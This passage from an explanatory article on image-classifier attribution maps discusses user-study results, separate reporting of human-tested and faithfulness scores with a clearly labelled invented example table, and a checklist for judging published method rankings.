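| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Vanilla gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict its output. The vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients significantly helped with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that a map can show which part of an image the network used but not what it detected there. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, for example, people still don't know which property of the ears matters.

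Deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relation to usefulness. This doesn't show that faithfulness itself is useless, because deletion is an imperfect measure of it and the comparison covered only six methods.

Neither study measured behavioural validity. A map that showed the husky network's reliance on snow would probably score low on it, even if the map was useful.

### Reporting two scores side by side

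Researchers who rank attribution methods should report primate scores and faithfulness scores separately. *There is More to Attention* (2025) is a partial precedent, since it reports faithfulness, stability and agreement with human gaze separately. The numbers below are invented. The primate score uses 240 photographs, and the faithfulness score is insertion minus deletion, averaged over a grey and a blurred fill. Brackets show 95% intervals.

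| Method | Primate-tested score | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.63) | 0.48 (0.45 to 0.51) |
| B | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | 0.17 (0.14 to 0.20) |
| C | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.39) | 0.52 (0.49 to 0.55) |
| D | 0.30 (0.18 to 0.41) | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) |
| E | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.59) | 0.35 (0.32 to 0.38) |
| Edge detector (control) | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.46) | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) |

Method A does well in both columns, so its maps are reasonable evidence that the network uses pixels that are also enough for people. Method B finds the pixels people need, but its maps explain the network no better than an edge detector. Method D doesn't beat the control in either column, so it can be dropped.

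Methods A and C both seem faithful to the same network, yet their primate scores differ widely. One possible reason is that the network can recognise a zebra from either the stripes or a watermark, and each method picks out a different one. Another is that C selects scattered pixels that the network can use but people can't. Looking at the maps and repeating the test with tiles of equal size would help distinguish between these explanations.

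Method E's narrow interval is misleading because it reflects only the choice of photographs. If the method's faithfulness score were 0.50 with the grey fill and 0.20 with the blurred one, the uncertainty due to the fill would be much larger than the interval suggests. Researchers should report the score for each fill whenever the results differ this much.

Someone auditing a classifier should choose a method by the faithfulness column, which favours A and C. C's low primate score is no reason to reject it, and may even be a useful lead. The auditor should look first at photographs where C's top pixels are enough for the network but not for people, because a watermark or snowy background would show up there. If the auditor will read the maps by eye, they should then run a usefulness test like the one with huskies.

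The primate column matters more for forming hypotheses about vision. A, B and E all highlight parts of the image that people may rely on, and experiments on people can test whether they do, even if the maps are unfaithful. But a claim that people and the network recognise objects from the same pixels needs evidence from both columns, and only A has it.

### A checklist for published rankings

1. Did primates view the masked images, or only the network?
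2. How many photographs did the researchers use, and do the intervals come from resampling photographs?
3. Do the methods beat random, central and edge-based masks that show the same number of pixels?
4. Does the order hold with a second fill, pixel budget and network?
5. Did the researchers use signed, absolute or squared scores, and did they smooth any of the maps?
6. Is a high score good or bad on each test? *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also warns that scores from different kinds of test can't be compared directly.
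7. Did any method train on, or search for, the score that ranks it?
8. Do at least two different kinds of faithfulness test agree, such as deletion and a planted feature?
9. If the researchers claim that the maps help users, did they test users?
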